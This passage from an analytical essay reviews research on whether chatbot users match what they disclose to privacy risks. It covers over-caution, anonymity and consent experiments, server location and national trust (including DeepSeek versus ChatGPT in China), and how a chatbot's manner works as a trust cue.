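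These were other people's comments, and participants might notice more in messages about their own lives, or try harder to protect themselves. But they had also been told in the practice round to look for hidden clues, which ordinary users have little reason to do. Among participants, 28% were not at all concerned about what a model could infer from any of their four comments, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four.

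### Too much caution

Some of these errors make the risk look larger than it is. Participants in the inference study saw threats that weren't there, and one in ten people in the UK survey thought opting out of training was useless. Such mistakes are harmful if they lead people to withhold information that would have improved the answer.

Many people say they hold back. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 37% of those who used chatbots in their leisure time and 29% of those who used them at work said they didn't use them with sensitive information at all. Gumusel and colleagues found that 95% of their participants were hesitant to share a credit card number and 70% medical information. A chatbot hardly ever needs a card number to answer a question, but withholding medical information can make the answer worse or even dangerous.

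Malki and colleagues asked people to assume that the information was relevant to their task, and 21% were still not at all willing to share their health and medical history. The question was hypothetical, though, and people tend to be more cautious about imagined disclosures than real ones. People may also overlook what they have already disclosed. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks what to do about depression may not think of the question as sharing sensitive information.

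Six participants in the UK survey said that removing personal details made the answers less relevant, and one of them found the responses "too generic". None of these surveys followed people to see what they lost by withholding information. Some people who don't tell a chatbot about a symptom will tell a doctor instead, and they may lose nothing. Withholding seems to be common, but it is unclear how much of it is excessive.

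### Does knowing more lead to more protection?

Ignorance does not seem to be the main reason people leave protective settings unused. In the UK survey, 61 of the 211 participants knew about the training opt-out and 15 had used it, which is at most a quarter of those who knew. If everyone had known and opted out at that rate, the share opting out would have risen from 7% to at most 25%, and probably less, because people who care about privacy are more likely to have found the setting already. Many of those who did not opt out may not have minded, since 74% of participants were at most slightly concerned about training.

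Grosse and Ebert's results also suggest that knowing the risks doesn't by itself determine what people disclose. Of the people who used chatbots at work, 22% said they always edited out sensitive details, compared with 13% of those who used them in their leisure time. Most people in each group were also in the other, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Workplace rules or a duty to protect clients might explain it. People's ratings of their own skill with technology and with chatbots did not predict whether they edited their messages in either setting.

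People can also notice a risk and do nothing about it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, a small 2026 study, gave participants a tool that flagged sensitive details in their messages. Four participants noticed or suspected that the tool had missed some details, such as a bank account number, but did nothing to protect that information. Participants in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, another 2026 study, said that seeing their data flagged had made them more careful, but the study did not measure whether this lasted.

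*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest argument against blaming users' disclosures on ignorance. The researchers interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of these also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants who knew a lot about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more protective than those who knew little. The researchers conclude that users have a "deficit of options". Many participants understood the risks but could not afford therapy, had lost their insurance or had nobody to talk to. One could not afford therapy at 200 dollars or at a discounted rate.

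For someone who would otherwise tell nobody, confiding in a chatbot may be worth a considerable risk, so a well-informed user who keeps confiding may be well calibrated. Another participant's reasoning is harder to defend. She thought that since companies were going to use her data anyway, she might as well get some advice out of it. She was resigned to that use and overlooked what the company could learn only from her.

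The study probably makes knowledge of the risks look less important than it is. It included only people who used a chatbot for support every week, so it missed anyone who had learned about the risks and stopped. Some participants had also acted on what they knew. Several chose Claude over ChatGPT for its privacy protections, while others used temporary chats or a service that didn't require an account. These participants knew of a safer option and could switch to it with little effort.

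Ignorance and a lack of options therefore seem to explain different choices. Opting out of training in ChatGPT is free, so a lack of options can't explain why so few people do it. Ignorance explains part of this, and indifference probably explains much of the rest. But someone who confides in a chatbot because she can't afford a therapist would gain little from a better explanation of how deletion works. She might gain more from learning which of two equally helpful chatbots is safer, as long as her information stays up to date. The participants who preferred Claude liked that, under Anthropic's stated protections at the time, it would not link sessions, but Claude now has a memory feature too.

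## Do people disclose less when data practices are worse?

Some users respond to data practices. In interviews by Vecchione and colleagues, several people said they chose Claude over ChatGPT because of its privacy protections. To find out whether users in general respond this way, researchers need to vary the practices and keep everything else the same. Two experiments did this with written scenarios. Participants judged acceptability in one and reported their intentions in the other, so neither experiment recorded what anyone typed.

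### Two experiments with scenarios

The 300 ChatGPT users in the vignette experiment by Tran and colleagues judged what might happen to conversations they had already had. In each vignette an organisation had received their conversations, and the researchers varied seven details at random:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurance company, a big tech company or a charity
- its location (the United States, the European Union or China)
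- its purpose, from training AI models to personalising ads or fighting terrorism
- the content, either all conversations or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions
- whether anyone had asked the user for consent, only informed them, or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether software had removed identifying details

In all, participants gave 9,000 ratings of appropriateness and 9,000 of concern, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

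In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 US adults whether they would take part in studies that involved talking to a chatbot, a decision that comes before disclosure. Each person responded to 12 invitations, which differed in topic (medical advice or films), the chatbot's developer (OpenAI or the National Science Foundation, a US government agency) and five data practices, including how long the researchers would keep the conversation and who else could use it. Participants accepted 61% of the invitations.

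| What varied | Ratings of appropriateness (Tran and colleagues) | Willingness to take part (Alzughbi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | 1.4 points lower without anonymisation, and 2.0 lower if identifying details stayed in | About 40% if identifiable, 60% if partly anonymised, over 80% if fully anonymised |
| Notice and consent | 4.2 points lower if nobody told the user | Lower if nobody would tell participants about later uses |
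| Recipient or developer | No detectable effect | No overall effect |
| Purpose or training | No detectable effect | Higher if training would personalise the chatbot |
| Content or topic | No detectable effect | Lower for medical advice than for films |
| Storage time | Not varied | Lower for indefinite storage than for two months |

### How much does anonymity matter?

The effects in the vignette experiment are small. Suppose a US hospital receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. If it asked for consent first, anonymised the conversations and removed identifying details, the statistical model predicts an appropriateness rating of 41, which indicates mild disapproval. If it did none of this and never told the user, the predicted rating falls only to 34, and predicted concern rises from 62 to 68.

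In the other experiment, full anonymity doubled the share of people willing to take part. The wording may explain some of this difference. Alzughbi and colleagues stated that an identifiable conversation would carry the participant's name and email address, and that nobody could trace a fully anonymised one. Tran and colleagues only described the conversations as anonymised or not anonymised, and varied the removal of identifying details separately. Some of their vignettes therefore described "anonymised" conversations that still contained identifying details, which must have been hard to interpret.

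The decisions also differed, because someone who declines an invitation avoids the exposure, whereas the ChatGPT users were judging something that had already happened to them. They had a lot at stake, since nearly half had discussed health with ChatGPT and 27% had used it for mental health support. They also tended to doubt that their chats would stay private (average agreement was 40 out of 100), so they may not have believed in the safeguards.

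Some participants may not have read the vignettes closely. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made participants spend at least five seconds on each one, but dropped the rule because the survey took notably longer and participants liked it less. Many people had presumably been spending less than five seconds on a text of nearly 60 words. Skimming would shrink every effect, but perhaps not equally. The three details that mattered, which were consent, anonymity and identifying details, were the easiest for a hurried reader to find because each had its own short sentence at the end. Recipient, location and purpose shared a long sentence at the beginning.

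Alzughbi and colleagues' result is therefore probably the better guide to how people react when they understand a practice and can refuse it. It also suggests that most people are not fully resigned, because resigned people would have expected the worst from every study and answered much the same each time.

It also makes sense for people to care about being identifiable, since a leaked conversation can hardly hurt someone nobody can identify. But the participants were reacting to a promise of anonymity, and Alzughbi and colleagues acknowledge that full anonymity is extremely hard to guarantee in free conversation. People who open up because of such a promise are calibrated to the actual risk only if the researchers can keep it.

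### Notice, consent and storage

Both experiments suggest that people care about being told how others use their data, but that also being asked for consent matters little. In the vignettes, informing users without asking for their consent lowered appropriateness ratings by only 0.4 points compared with asking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Being informed seems to account for nearly all of the result that Tran and colleagues describe as showing the importance of informed consent. Asking may have made little difference because the vignettes didn't specify whether the user had agreed.

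Alzughbi and colleagues compared four ways researchers could handle later uses of a conversation: do nothing further, inform participants, let them opt out, or ask them to opt in. Each of the last three made people more willing than doing nothing did, with no significant differences among them.

This is odd if people are responding to risk. A choice makes the bus driver safer because she can refuse, but telling her that another company now has her conversation doesn't protect her from that company. Alzughbi and colleagues suggest that promising to inform people may deter researchers from uses they would not want to admit to, in which case notice lowers the risk somewhat. But people may also like being treated fairly, as the customers in Culnan and Armstrong's study seemed to.

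People were less willing to take part when storage was riskier, but not in proportion to the risk. They were less willing if the researchers would keep their data indefinitely than if they would keep it for two months. Willingness did not differ significantly between two months and four years, although data kept for four years is 24 times as exposed if a breach is equally likely every month. The extra time would matter little for a fully anonymised conversation but could matter a lot for one with a name and email address attached.

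Liu, Hu and colleagues also varied consent and storage in *Prevalence Overshadows Concerns?*, a study of 846 people's views on health consultations with chatbots in China. After a warning about the risks, participants put up to ten health questions to a trial chatbot built on GPT-3.5. They then rated how acceptable it would be for different recipients to get various kinds of health information under different conditions.

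Liu and colleagues report that 77% of participants were inclined to use such a service and 73% would follow its advice. The researchers describe an "illusion" in which people's knowledge and concerns about privacy contradict what they find acceptable. Everyone used the same trial chatbot, so the study can show which data practices people accept, but not whether they tell a chatbot less when its practices are worse.

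Flemings and Annavaram (2026) found something similar in *PrivacySim*. They had language models predict individual people's answers in five privacy studies, including this one and the vignette experiment. Giving the models a person's experience with AI often improved predictions more than giving them the person's stated attitudes to privacy. But even the best model matched only about 40% of the answers, so this is weak evidence that people's attitudes don't guide what they accept.

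### Does it matter who gets the conversation?

An insurance company could do more damage with a health conversation than a hospital could. Tran and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two, though they had expected people to be more worried about insurers and big tech companies. They suggest that people may object to sharing regardless of the recipient, or may draw distinctions the vignettes did not capture.

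The study may also have been too imprecise to detect a difference. It divided the vignettes among seven recipients but only two levels of anonymity, so its estimates for recipients are less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the extra concern about an insurer, compared with a hospital, runs from about −1 to 3.4 points. That range includes 2.3 points, the size of the effect that Tran and colleagues did detect from leaving in identifying details. If insurers caused two points more concern than hospitals, a study like this would miss it more often than not. So it is too early to conclude that people care about safeguards but not about recipients. But the difference is unlikely to be much larger than three points on a 100-point scale, which is surprisingly small for such different recipients.

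The same caution applies to location, which made no detectable difference to concern. (For appropriateness, the published table repeats the figures for two of the recipients in the rows for locations, apparently by mistake.)

In Alzughbi and colleagues' study, broader access to the data made no significant difference overall to people's willingness to take part (p = 0.33), although the abstract reports that it made them less willing. Giving outside researchers and companies access made people less willing if the conversations were identifiable or only partly anonymised, but more willing if they were fully anonymised.

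That would be good calibration, because sharing anonymous data widely can help research with little risk to the participant, while each new recipient of identifiable data adds risk. But the pattern may be a coincidence. Seven features make 56 possible pairs and triples. If the researchers tested them all, about three would look significant by chance, and they report five significant combinations for willingness to take part.

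Who developed the chatbot also made no overall difference. Participants may not have known how to interpret this detail, since 84% were unaware of any distinction between corporate and independent AI models.

### Why did training make people more willing?

People were more willing to take part when the model would learn from their conversations to tailor its answers to their needs. Training to make the model more accurate did not significantly change willingness, but participants rated studies with either kind of training as more useful than studies without training. Their ratings of comfort, safety and trust did not differ significantly. They seem to have seen a benefit in training and no extra risk.

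The wording encouraged this by describing what training would achieve without mentioning that a model can memorise text and reveal it later. Alzughbi and colleagues accept that this framing may have influenced the result. Some invitations also promised both personalisation and full anonymity, which are hard to reconcile because a chatbot cannot tailor its answers to someone if nobody can trace the conversation back to that person.

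Even so, the preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Training probably adds less risk than long storage does, so a modest benefit could outweigh that added risk. Only 48% of participants knew that companies use what people type to train future models, but a better-informed group might reasonably have made the same choice.

Even when offered a benefit, people were reluctant to share some kinds of data. Tran and colleagues asked how willing people would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to let chatbots use their data in exchange for more personalized answers. The average was 63 for chat history, 35 for search history, 21 for access to their device and 17 for email. Respondents were much more willing to share chats than emails, even though they considered chats more sensitive. This can be reasonable, because the chatbot company already has the chats, and letting it use them again adds less risk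 than giving it access to an inbox.

Offering a premium subscription priced at 200 dollars a month instead raised the average for email to only 25. Tran and colleagues conclude that 200 dollars of value is not enough. But 72% of respondents used a free account, and a subscription is worth far less than its price to someone who would never buy it.

### What the research setting leaves out

The experiment may overstate how strongly chatbot users would react to bad data practices. Someone who declines a study invitation loses a small payment at most, and these invitations were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by declining. Chatbot users with a pressing question, like the bus driver who needs to know whether she can safely go to work, have more reason to put up with bad practices.

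The invitations also described all the data practices in one short paragraph. Alzughbi and colleagues call this a best case, because real consent forms are longer and harder to read. Privacy policies are even harder to read, and people can start typing without reading them. Participants may also have expected university researchers to treat them better than a company would. And a wary participant could accept every invitation but still tell the chatbot nothing important, so agreeing to take part doesn't show how much someone would disclose.

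Alzughbi and colleagues argue that participants decided deliberately. Their evidence is that ratings of comfort, safety, usefulness and trust accounted for the effects of the data practices on willingness to disclose. But comfort was by far the best predictor, and someone who decides on a gut feeling would also report feeling comfortable or uncomfortable. The result is therefore no better evidence of careful weighing than of a quick reaction to words like "indefinitely" or "your name".

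### People who also run their own model

A model on the user's own computer exposes nothing to a provider, so people who match what they disclose to the risk should tell it more than they tell ChatGPT. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, in *AI is from the devil*, surveyed 422 people from several countries. The 122 who used online services and also ran a model themselves reported sharing more than the 138 who used only online services.

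| | Online services only | Online services and own model |
|---|---|---|
| Use an online service at least once a day | 42% | Over 70% |
| Use one for emotional support | 12% | 40% |
| Use one for personal development | 24% | 56% |
| Have never shared anything about their mental health | 54% | 20% |
| Have never shared anything about their physical health | 39% | 18% |
| Have never shared details of their wealth | 62% | 36% |

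Lower risk can't explain this, because Zufferey and colleagues told people with their own model to report only what they shared with online services, where they faced the same risks as everyone else. Having a private model might have made them feel safer in general, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how worried people were about online services having their data.

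A better explanation is that people who set up their own model are enthusiasts who also use online services more often and for more purposes. Someone who has never asked a chatbot for emotional support has had fewer reasons to mention depression. But frequency alone should not have affected the answers, because respondents reported how often they shared something when it was relevant. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare people who use online services equally often and for the same purposes, and the survey results include no such comparison.

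It is also unclear how many of these people actually ran their own model. In a screening survey of nearly 2,000 people, 36% of those who used online services said they did. That seems very high for something that takes some technical skill, and Zufferey and colleagues did not ask which model or software people used. Some may have counted an app on their phone.

It would be most useful to compare what the same person tells the two kinds of chatbot. Half of those who used both gave privacy as a reason for sometimes choosing their own model. They may tell their most dangerous secrets only to their own model, while telling ChatGPT a great deal about everything else. If so, they respond to risk quite well, but a survey covering only online services cannot detect it.

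### Reactions outside experiments

A user who learns of worse data practices can type less, change a setting, or switch to another service. These can be equally sensible, but only typing less is a change in disclosure. We can infer little about disclosure from a changed setting. The 7% of participants in the UK survey who had opted out of training may have typed less afterwards, typed more because they felt protected, or carried on as before.

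Gumusel and colleagues asked Americans how likely they would be to review or adjust their privacy settings after using a chatbot. Some said they would, while others were indifferent or hesitant. Frequent users were more likely to say they would, and they also tended to report sharing only less sensitive details. The enthusiasts in the previous survey, by contrast, said they shared more of almost everything, so heavy use alone evidently doesn't determine how careful people are.

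When Zufferey and colleagues asked 258 users of online services what would make them stop using them, 53% gave a privacy-related reason, such as a leak or the sale of their data. The researchers point out that some of these things have already happened to chatbot users, yet the respondents were still using the services. They may not have heard about these incidents, or they may have meant a leak of their own conversations. The question also came at the end of a long survey about privacy, which would have put the subject on their minds. Among people who did not use chatbots, only 10% cited a lack of trust, while 65% said they had no need or opportunity.

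News about privacy does change what people talk about. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh of 2.5 million posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which found that users became more aware of and sensitive about privacy after security incidents and the release of features that raised privacy questions. These posts are real behaviour, but someone who complains about a leak on Reddit may still paste a medical report into ChatGPT. Members of a ChatGPT forum are also more likely than most users to hear about such incidents.

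Organisations have gone further. Zufferey and colleagues mention that Samsung banned employees from using ChatGPT and similar chatbots after some leaked confidential source code. According to Tran and colleagues, organisations in medicine, journalism and other fields have adopted open models to protect patient and client data. Organisations can pay someone to compare data practices and run a model, which few individuals can do.

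Researchers could also test individuals when a change reaches some users before others. When ads came to ChatGPT in the United States, users of the Free plan saw them and users of Plus did not. If people donated their chat histories, researchers could check whether Free users began to reveal less while Plus users over the same weeks did not. A drop in both groups would point to some other cause. No change in either group would be weak evidence of carelessness, because advertisers don't receive the conversations and the added risk is small.

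Anthropic's September 2025 policy change would be a tougher test, because users who left training on also accepted much longer data storage. Comparing them directly with users who turned it off would be misleading, since people who turn training off probably already care more about privacy. A fairer comparison would track each person before and after the change, and would separate those who noticed the new setting from those who didn't, because people who never noticed it had no reason to change what they typed.

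## Do people take into account which country's law applies?

People who know nothing about a company's data practices may still have an opinion of the country where their data is stored, and that country's law and officials both affect the risk. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, tested whether such opinions affect people's choices.

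In April 2024 the researchers described an imaginary AI app, Smart-Scan, to 1,734 people, about half in the United States and half in Europe. The app reads users' emails and helps them write better ones. The researchers randomly varied whether its servers were in the European Union, the United States or Hong Kong, which determined whose law protected the data. They also varied whether the app was on by default, and how much participants learned about the privacy risks to themselves and the people they emailed.

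Using the app would mean handing over a whole inbox, so willingness to use it is close to willingness to disclose. However, the app didn't exist, so nobody had to hand over anything. The ranges below come from four analyses that control for different variables.

| Change | Effect on willingness to use the app |
|---|---|
| EU servers instead of Hong Kong | 8 to 11 percentage points higher |
| US servers instead of Hong Kong | 3 to 7 points higher, but significant only in the simplest analysis |
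| Servers in the participant's own jurisdiction | 4 to 6 points higher |
| The user has to turn the app on | About 2 points lower, not significant |
| More detail about the risks | About 3 points lower, not significant |

Defaults and risk information may still make a difference despite the last two results. The extra information could plausibly have changed people's willingness by anything from an 8-point drop to a 1-point rise. When the researchers applied stricter rules about whose answers to count, the information did make people less willing. Defaults work partly because people never get round to changing a setting, and a survey that asks everyone for an answer removes that effect.

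Personal attitudes mattered far more than any of these changes to the app. The changes and whether the participant was American together explained under 2% of the variation in willingness. Adding age, gender and home bias raised this to about 6%, and adding attitudes to privacy, risk, trust and AI raised it to 30%. Much of people's caution therefore came from their existing attitudes and would presumably have been the same wherever the servers were.

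### The law or the place?

Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that the stronger protection of EU law reassures people. An earlier working paper on the same experiment, *Privacy concerns and willingness to adopt AI products* (Gutmann, Brandimarte and colleagues, 2025), also attributes the difference to stricter privacy protection. But most of the evidence comes from comparing Hong Kong with the West. The gap between EU and US servers was only 4 to 5 points, and in the simplest analysis it could easily be due to chance.

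Moving the servers changed both the place and the law, so participants may have reacted to their opinion of Hong Kong without having any view of its privacy rules. In a further test, the researchers varied how much they stressed the legal protection in each jurisdiction, and this made no difference. If people were responding to the content of the law, stressing it should have strengthened the effect, unless they already knew what the law said.

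The researchers suggest that companies could keep their servers in the EU or extend EU-style protection to servers in the United States. The second option would reassure people only if they care about the law itself. To test whether they do, researchers could describe the same Hong Kong server to some people as bound by EU rules and to others as bound by local rules.

National loyalty may explain part of the result. In the summed estimates from one analysis, Americans preferred US servers to Hong Kong servers by about 10 points and EU servers to Hong Kong servers by about 8. Europeans preferred EU servers to Hong Kong servers by more than 14 points and US servers to Hong Kong servers by 4. If both groups had cared only about strict privacy law, both should have preferred EU servers. This calculation assumes that Americans and Europeans are equally biased towards home. When the researchers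 dropped that assumption, home bias was significant only for Americans, though this doesn't show that Europeans have less of it.

### Why other studies found little effect

In a vignette experiment by Tran and colleagues, Americans were only 0.8 points more concerned on a 100-point scale when a Chinese organisation, rather than an American one, received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers had expected a foreign recipient to cause more concern than an American one.

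Imprecise estimates don't explain the difference between the two experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the Chinese recipient runs from about −0.6 to 2.2 points. Even 2.2 points is about 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the gap between EU and Hong Kong servers was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The difference in tasks may explain it better, since Smart-Scan's potential users could avoid a bad location by refusing the app, while the vignettes offered no such choice. A third study lets us check whether having a choice is enough. Prince and Wallsten (2023), in *Do People Around the World Care Where Their Data Are Stored?*, surveyed people in seven countries about banks, health apps, smart home devices, smartphones and social media, aiming for 325 people per product in each country. Each person chose ten times among four privacy arrangements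 with different monthly payments. A given type of data could go to nobody, or to outside companies in the person's own country, anywhere, or anywhere except China and Russia.

Prince and Wallsten then calculated how much more people would have to be paid to accept their data being shared internationally rather than only within their own country. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 175 combinations of country, product and data type, compared with about nine expected by chance. Most of the 22 involved bank balances, facial images, home addresses or phone numbers, and none involved health.

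People in five of the countries, including the United States and the UK, showed no clear wish to exclude China and Russia. People in Japan and South Korea tended to prefer arrangements that included those two countries. Prince and Wallsten suggest that they saw a drawback in cutting off a major trading partner. The wording may also have played a role. Only the arrangement that excluded China and Russia mentioned them, and the mention could have made international sharing sound more dangerous.

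| | Brandimarte and colleagues | Prince and Wallsten | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Said whether they would use an app | Chose among arrangements with payments | Rated sharing that had already happened |
| What the location described | The servers storing the data | Outside companies receiving the data | The organisation receiving the chats |
| Details to consider | 3, in one scenario | 5 to 7, in each of 10 choices | 7, in each of 30 vignettes |
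| Effect of location | Clear for the EU over Hong Kong | Rare | None detected |

So having a choice doesn't seem to be enough to make people care about location. In both studies where location had little effect, the data went to outsiders, which people may dislike wherever the outsiders are, and participants had many details to skim past. An ordinary chatbot user is closer to the Smart-Scan case because the provider itself stores her words. But she is unlikely to see the server's location in a short description just before she decides what to type.

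### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Some people regularly choose between chatbots from rival countries. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence that the chatbot is competent and reliable. Affective trust is closer to an emotional bond, and was measured partly by asking whether people were willing to share their work progress, emotional state and creative ideas with the chatbot.

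| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, everyone | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| Affective trust, everyone | 3.44 | 3.18 |
| Affective trust, people with low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Affective trust, people with high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 |

DeepSeek's lead in affective trust was almost five times as large among people who trusted the government's handling of AI as among those who did not. Huang and colleagues argue that people transfer their trust in institutions to the chatbots those institutions regulate. Other causes, such as better Chinese or easier access, could explain DeepSeek's small overall advantage, but they don't readily explain the difference between the two groups.

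This could be a judgement about risk, since people who trust the authorities to enforce privacy rules and not to misuse their data have reason to feel safer with a Chinese service. But patriotic people may simply like both their government and their country's best-known chatbot. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it measured trust, not disclosure. It also left out people who used only Chinese chatbots, who may be more suspicious of foreign ones.

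For Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025, and 17 of them strongly preferred Chinese tools. A teacher said that using Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, felt like supporting her own team. An office worker said she could defend her rights as a citizen if something went wrong in China, but wouldn't know whom to call if her data leaked in the United States.

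### Who could harm the user?

A graduate student told Qu and Wang that she normally used DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't know what she had said and she wouldn't get into trouble.

The apparent double standard that Qu and Wang describe makes sense once the harms are separated. Someone can hurt her with a message only if they can get it, have a reason to use it and have some power over her. The US government may be able to get her complaint but has little reason to care about it. Her university cares a great deal and can punish her, so the risk from it depends on whether the university, or an official who would tell it, could get the message.

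The formula for expected harm gives the same result. Suppose a foreign company is more likely to misuse her messages because she has no practical way to complain about it, while a complaint she types into a Chinese service is more likely to reach her university.

| Harm | Cost if it happens | Chance with DeepSeek | Expected cost | Chance with ChatGPT | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company misuses a message | 100 dollars | 1 in 100 | 1 dollar | 1 in 20 | 5 dollars |
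| The university punishes her for a complaint | 5,000 dollars | 1 in 500 | 10 dollars | 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 dollars |

An everyday question carries only the first risk, so DeepSeek is safer, with an expected cost of 1 dollar compared with 5 for ChatGPT. A complaint carries both risks, for a total of 11 dollars with DeepSeek and 5.50 with ChatGPT. The student switches to ChatGPT because the complaint gives somebody at home a reason to harm her, not because either country's law has changed.

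No ranking of countries by the strength of their privacy law can therefore show where every user's words are safest, because strict rules for companies protect a user less if she mainly fears the state that enforces them. Prince and Wallsten note that laws requiring companies to store data domestically may protect people from foreign surveillance while making surveillance by their own government easier. The office worker and the student could both be right, because the Chinese state can protect one of them from a careless company and act against the other for what she says.

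The student's reasoning is good, but whether it protects her depends on how she reaches ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues report that people in China get around restrictions on foreign models with VPNs, which route their traffic through another country, or with mirror services, which pass their messages to the model. A mirror service's operator may be able to read her complaint. If that operator is in China, the authorities could demand the complaint from it, and she would have gained little by avoiding DeepSeek.

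Her account is still among the clearest evidence of calibration by an individual, because she switches services depending on which harm she fears, but it is only one person's description of her own habits. Other interviewees took political questions to foreign chatbots for different reasons. A lawyer said that Chinese chatbots gave him stock answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms. He wanted a better answer, so his choice is weak evidence of how he judges privacy risks.

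### Attitudes in seven countries

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Chatbots to Confidants* that Europeans feel, if anything, less safe with chatbots than Americans do. If people's sense of safety followed the law, Europeans would feel safer. The researchers surveyed 4,641 people in November 2025 and asked the 1,343 who had used chatbots for emotional support how much they trusted the chatbots, including with sensitive information. The scores run from 1 to 5. Users could also paste in their most recent request for support, after removing identifying details.

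| Country | Trust and privacy score | Pasted in a message |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.30 | 67% |
| United States | 4.14 | 58% |
| France | 3.67 | 59% |
| Germany | 3.65 | 39% |
| Italy | 3.63 | 62% |
| Spain | 3.60 | 47% |
| Netherlands | 3.49 | 51% |

The UK kept privacy rules very similar to the GDPR when it left the EU, so British users have much the same legal rights as French or Dutch users. But British users' scores are closer to the Americans'.

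The scores are a rough measure of beliefs about privacy, because some of the ten questions they average ask whether the chatbot's information is credible or whether it suggests professional help. British and American users also gave higher scores for the benefits of chatbots and for their intention to use them, so they may be more enthusiastic about chatbots in general, or more inclined to agree with survey statements. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest other explanations, including the stigma of seeking help, long waits for care and the better quality of chatbots' English.

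The samples differed too, with people aged 25 to 34 making up 45% of the British participants but only 12% of the French. The difference in trust and privacy scores between the countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, religion and similar characteristics, but country then accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. This doesn't support their conclusion that demographic characteristics are the main influence, because the other 94% also includes every other difference between individuals.

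What people pasted in fits the divide between English-speaking and continental countries less well. Italians and French people were about as willing as Americans to share a message. But they were sharing it with researchers rather than a chatbot company, and 29% of all entries were things like filler text or refusals.

An older comparison also found that willingness to use apps didn't match the strength of countries' privacy laws. *Apps Against the Spread* (2020) asked people in China, Germany and the United States about hypothetical COVID-19 apps for purposes such as contact tracing and quarantine enforcement. People in China were the most willing to use them, followed by people in Germany and then the United States. Many people presumably considered the epidemic and their government as well as the rules on data.

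### Law, loyalty or news?

Some evidence from actual behaviour suggests that the law can matter. *Foreign apps gain after privacy regulations raise consumer comfort* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) reports that after the GDPR took effect, foreign apps gained places among the top 30 in EU countries while EU-based apps lost them. The researchers think Europeans had favoured local apps because they didn't trust foreign ones with their data, and worried less once every app had to follow the same rules.

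If so, the law reduced home bias. But the GDPR also made it harder for small companies to enter or stay in the market, which could have removed some European competition. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade* considers both effects and concludes that reassurance was more important. The rankings can't show whether the people downloading the apps knew what the law required.

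Huang and colleagues cite a pair of surveys by Li on the global governance of AI, in which people in China and the United States each trusted their own government most and the other country's least. Loyalty explains this better than a comparison of the two countries' laws, because groups judging the same laws by the same standard should have agreed on which were better. But people can also prefer their own country for practical reasons, since they usually know its legal system better and can use it more easily.

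Few people read privacy laws, so most of what they believe about them must come from news, officials or friends. Several Shanghai interviewees repeated state-backed claims about data safety. In the Netherlands, where trust was lowest, the data protection authority has warned that commercial AI therapy apps often harvest sensitive information. A strict law can therefore worry people more if the regulator it creates publicises what companies do wrong. This might help explain why continental Europeans feel less safe than Americans despite stronger rights, though the seven-country survey didn't cover what news people had seen.

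Worry about a country doesn't necessarily keep people away from its products. *User Intent to Use DeepSeek for Healthcare Purposes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Shamszare, 2025) reports that DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT in January 2025 as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The paper's survey of 556 DeepSeek users in India, the UK and the United States found that those who saw more risk in the service were less inclined to use it for health questions. The survey's questions about risk didn't mention where the company was based, so these users could have been thinking of China or of wrong medical advice. Americans who downloaded the app may also have used it for homework and recipes, and asked about their symptoms on a service they trusted more.

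## How do a chatbot's design and manner affect what people reveal?

Users notice how a chatbot talks, but few know where its servers are. The provider decides how warm or businesslike it sounds, whether it asks about users' lives, and whether it brings up earlier conversations. Such features can act as trust cues, which make a service seem trustworthy.

A trust cue carries information about risk only if it is more common among safe services than among dangerous ones. Suppose every provider is either careful or careless with data. A user who notices a cue should then revise the odds that hers is careful:

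$$\frac{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{careless}\mid\text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{careless})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{careful})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{careless})}$$

A chatbot's warm manner is probably weak evidence that its provider is careful, because warmth is no harder for a careless provider to produce than for a careful one. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of both careful and careless providers give their chatbots a warm manner, warmth shouldn't change a user's estimate of whether a provider is careful. If 40% of careful providers but only 4% of careless ones publish an outside security audit, a user who had thought the odds were even should put them at 10 to 1 in favor of careful after seeing an audit.

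A chatbot feature can be a good reason to disclose more if it makes the answer more useful, even if users can't judge the risk from it. When a chatbot asks the bus driver about her job, she learns nothing about how its provider handles data, but her reply could lead it to advise her to stop driving.

### A listener that does not judge

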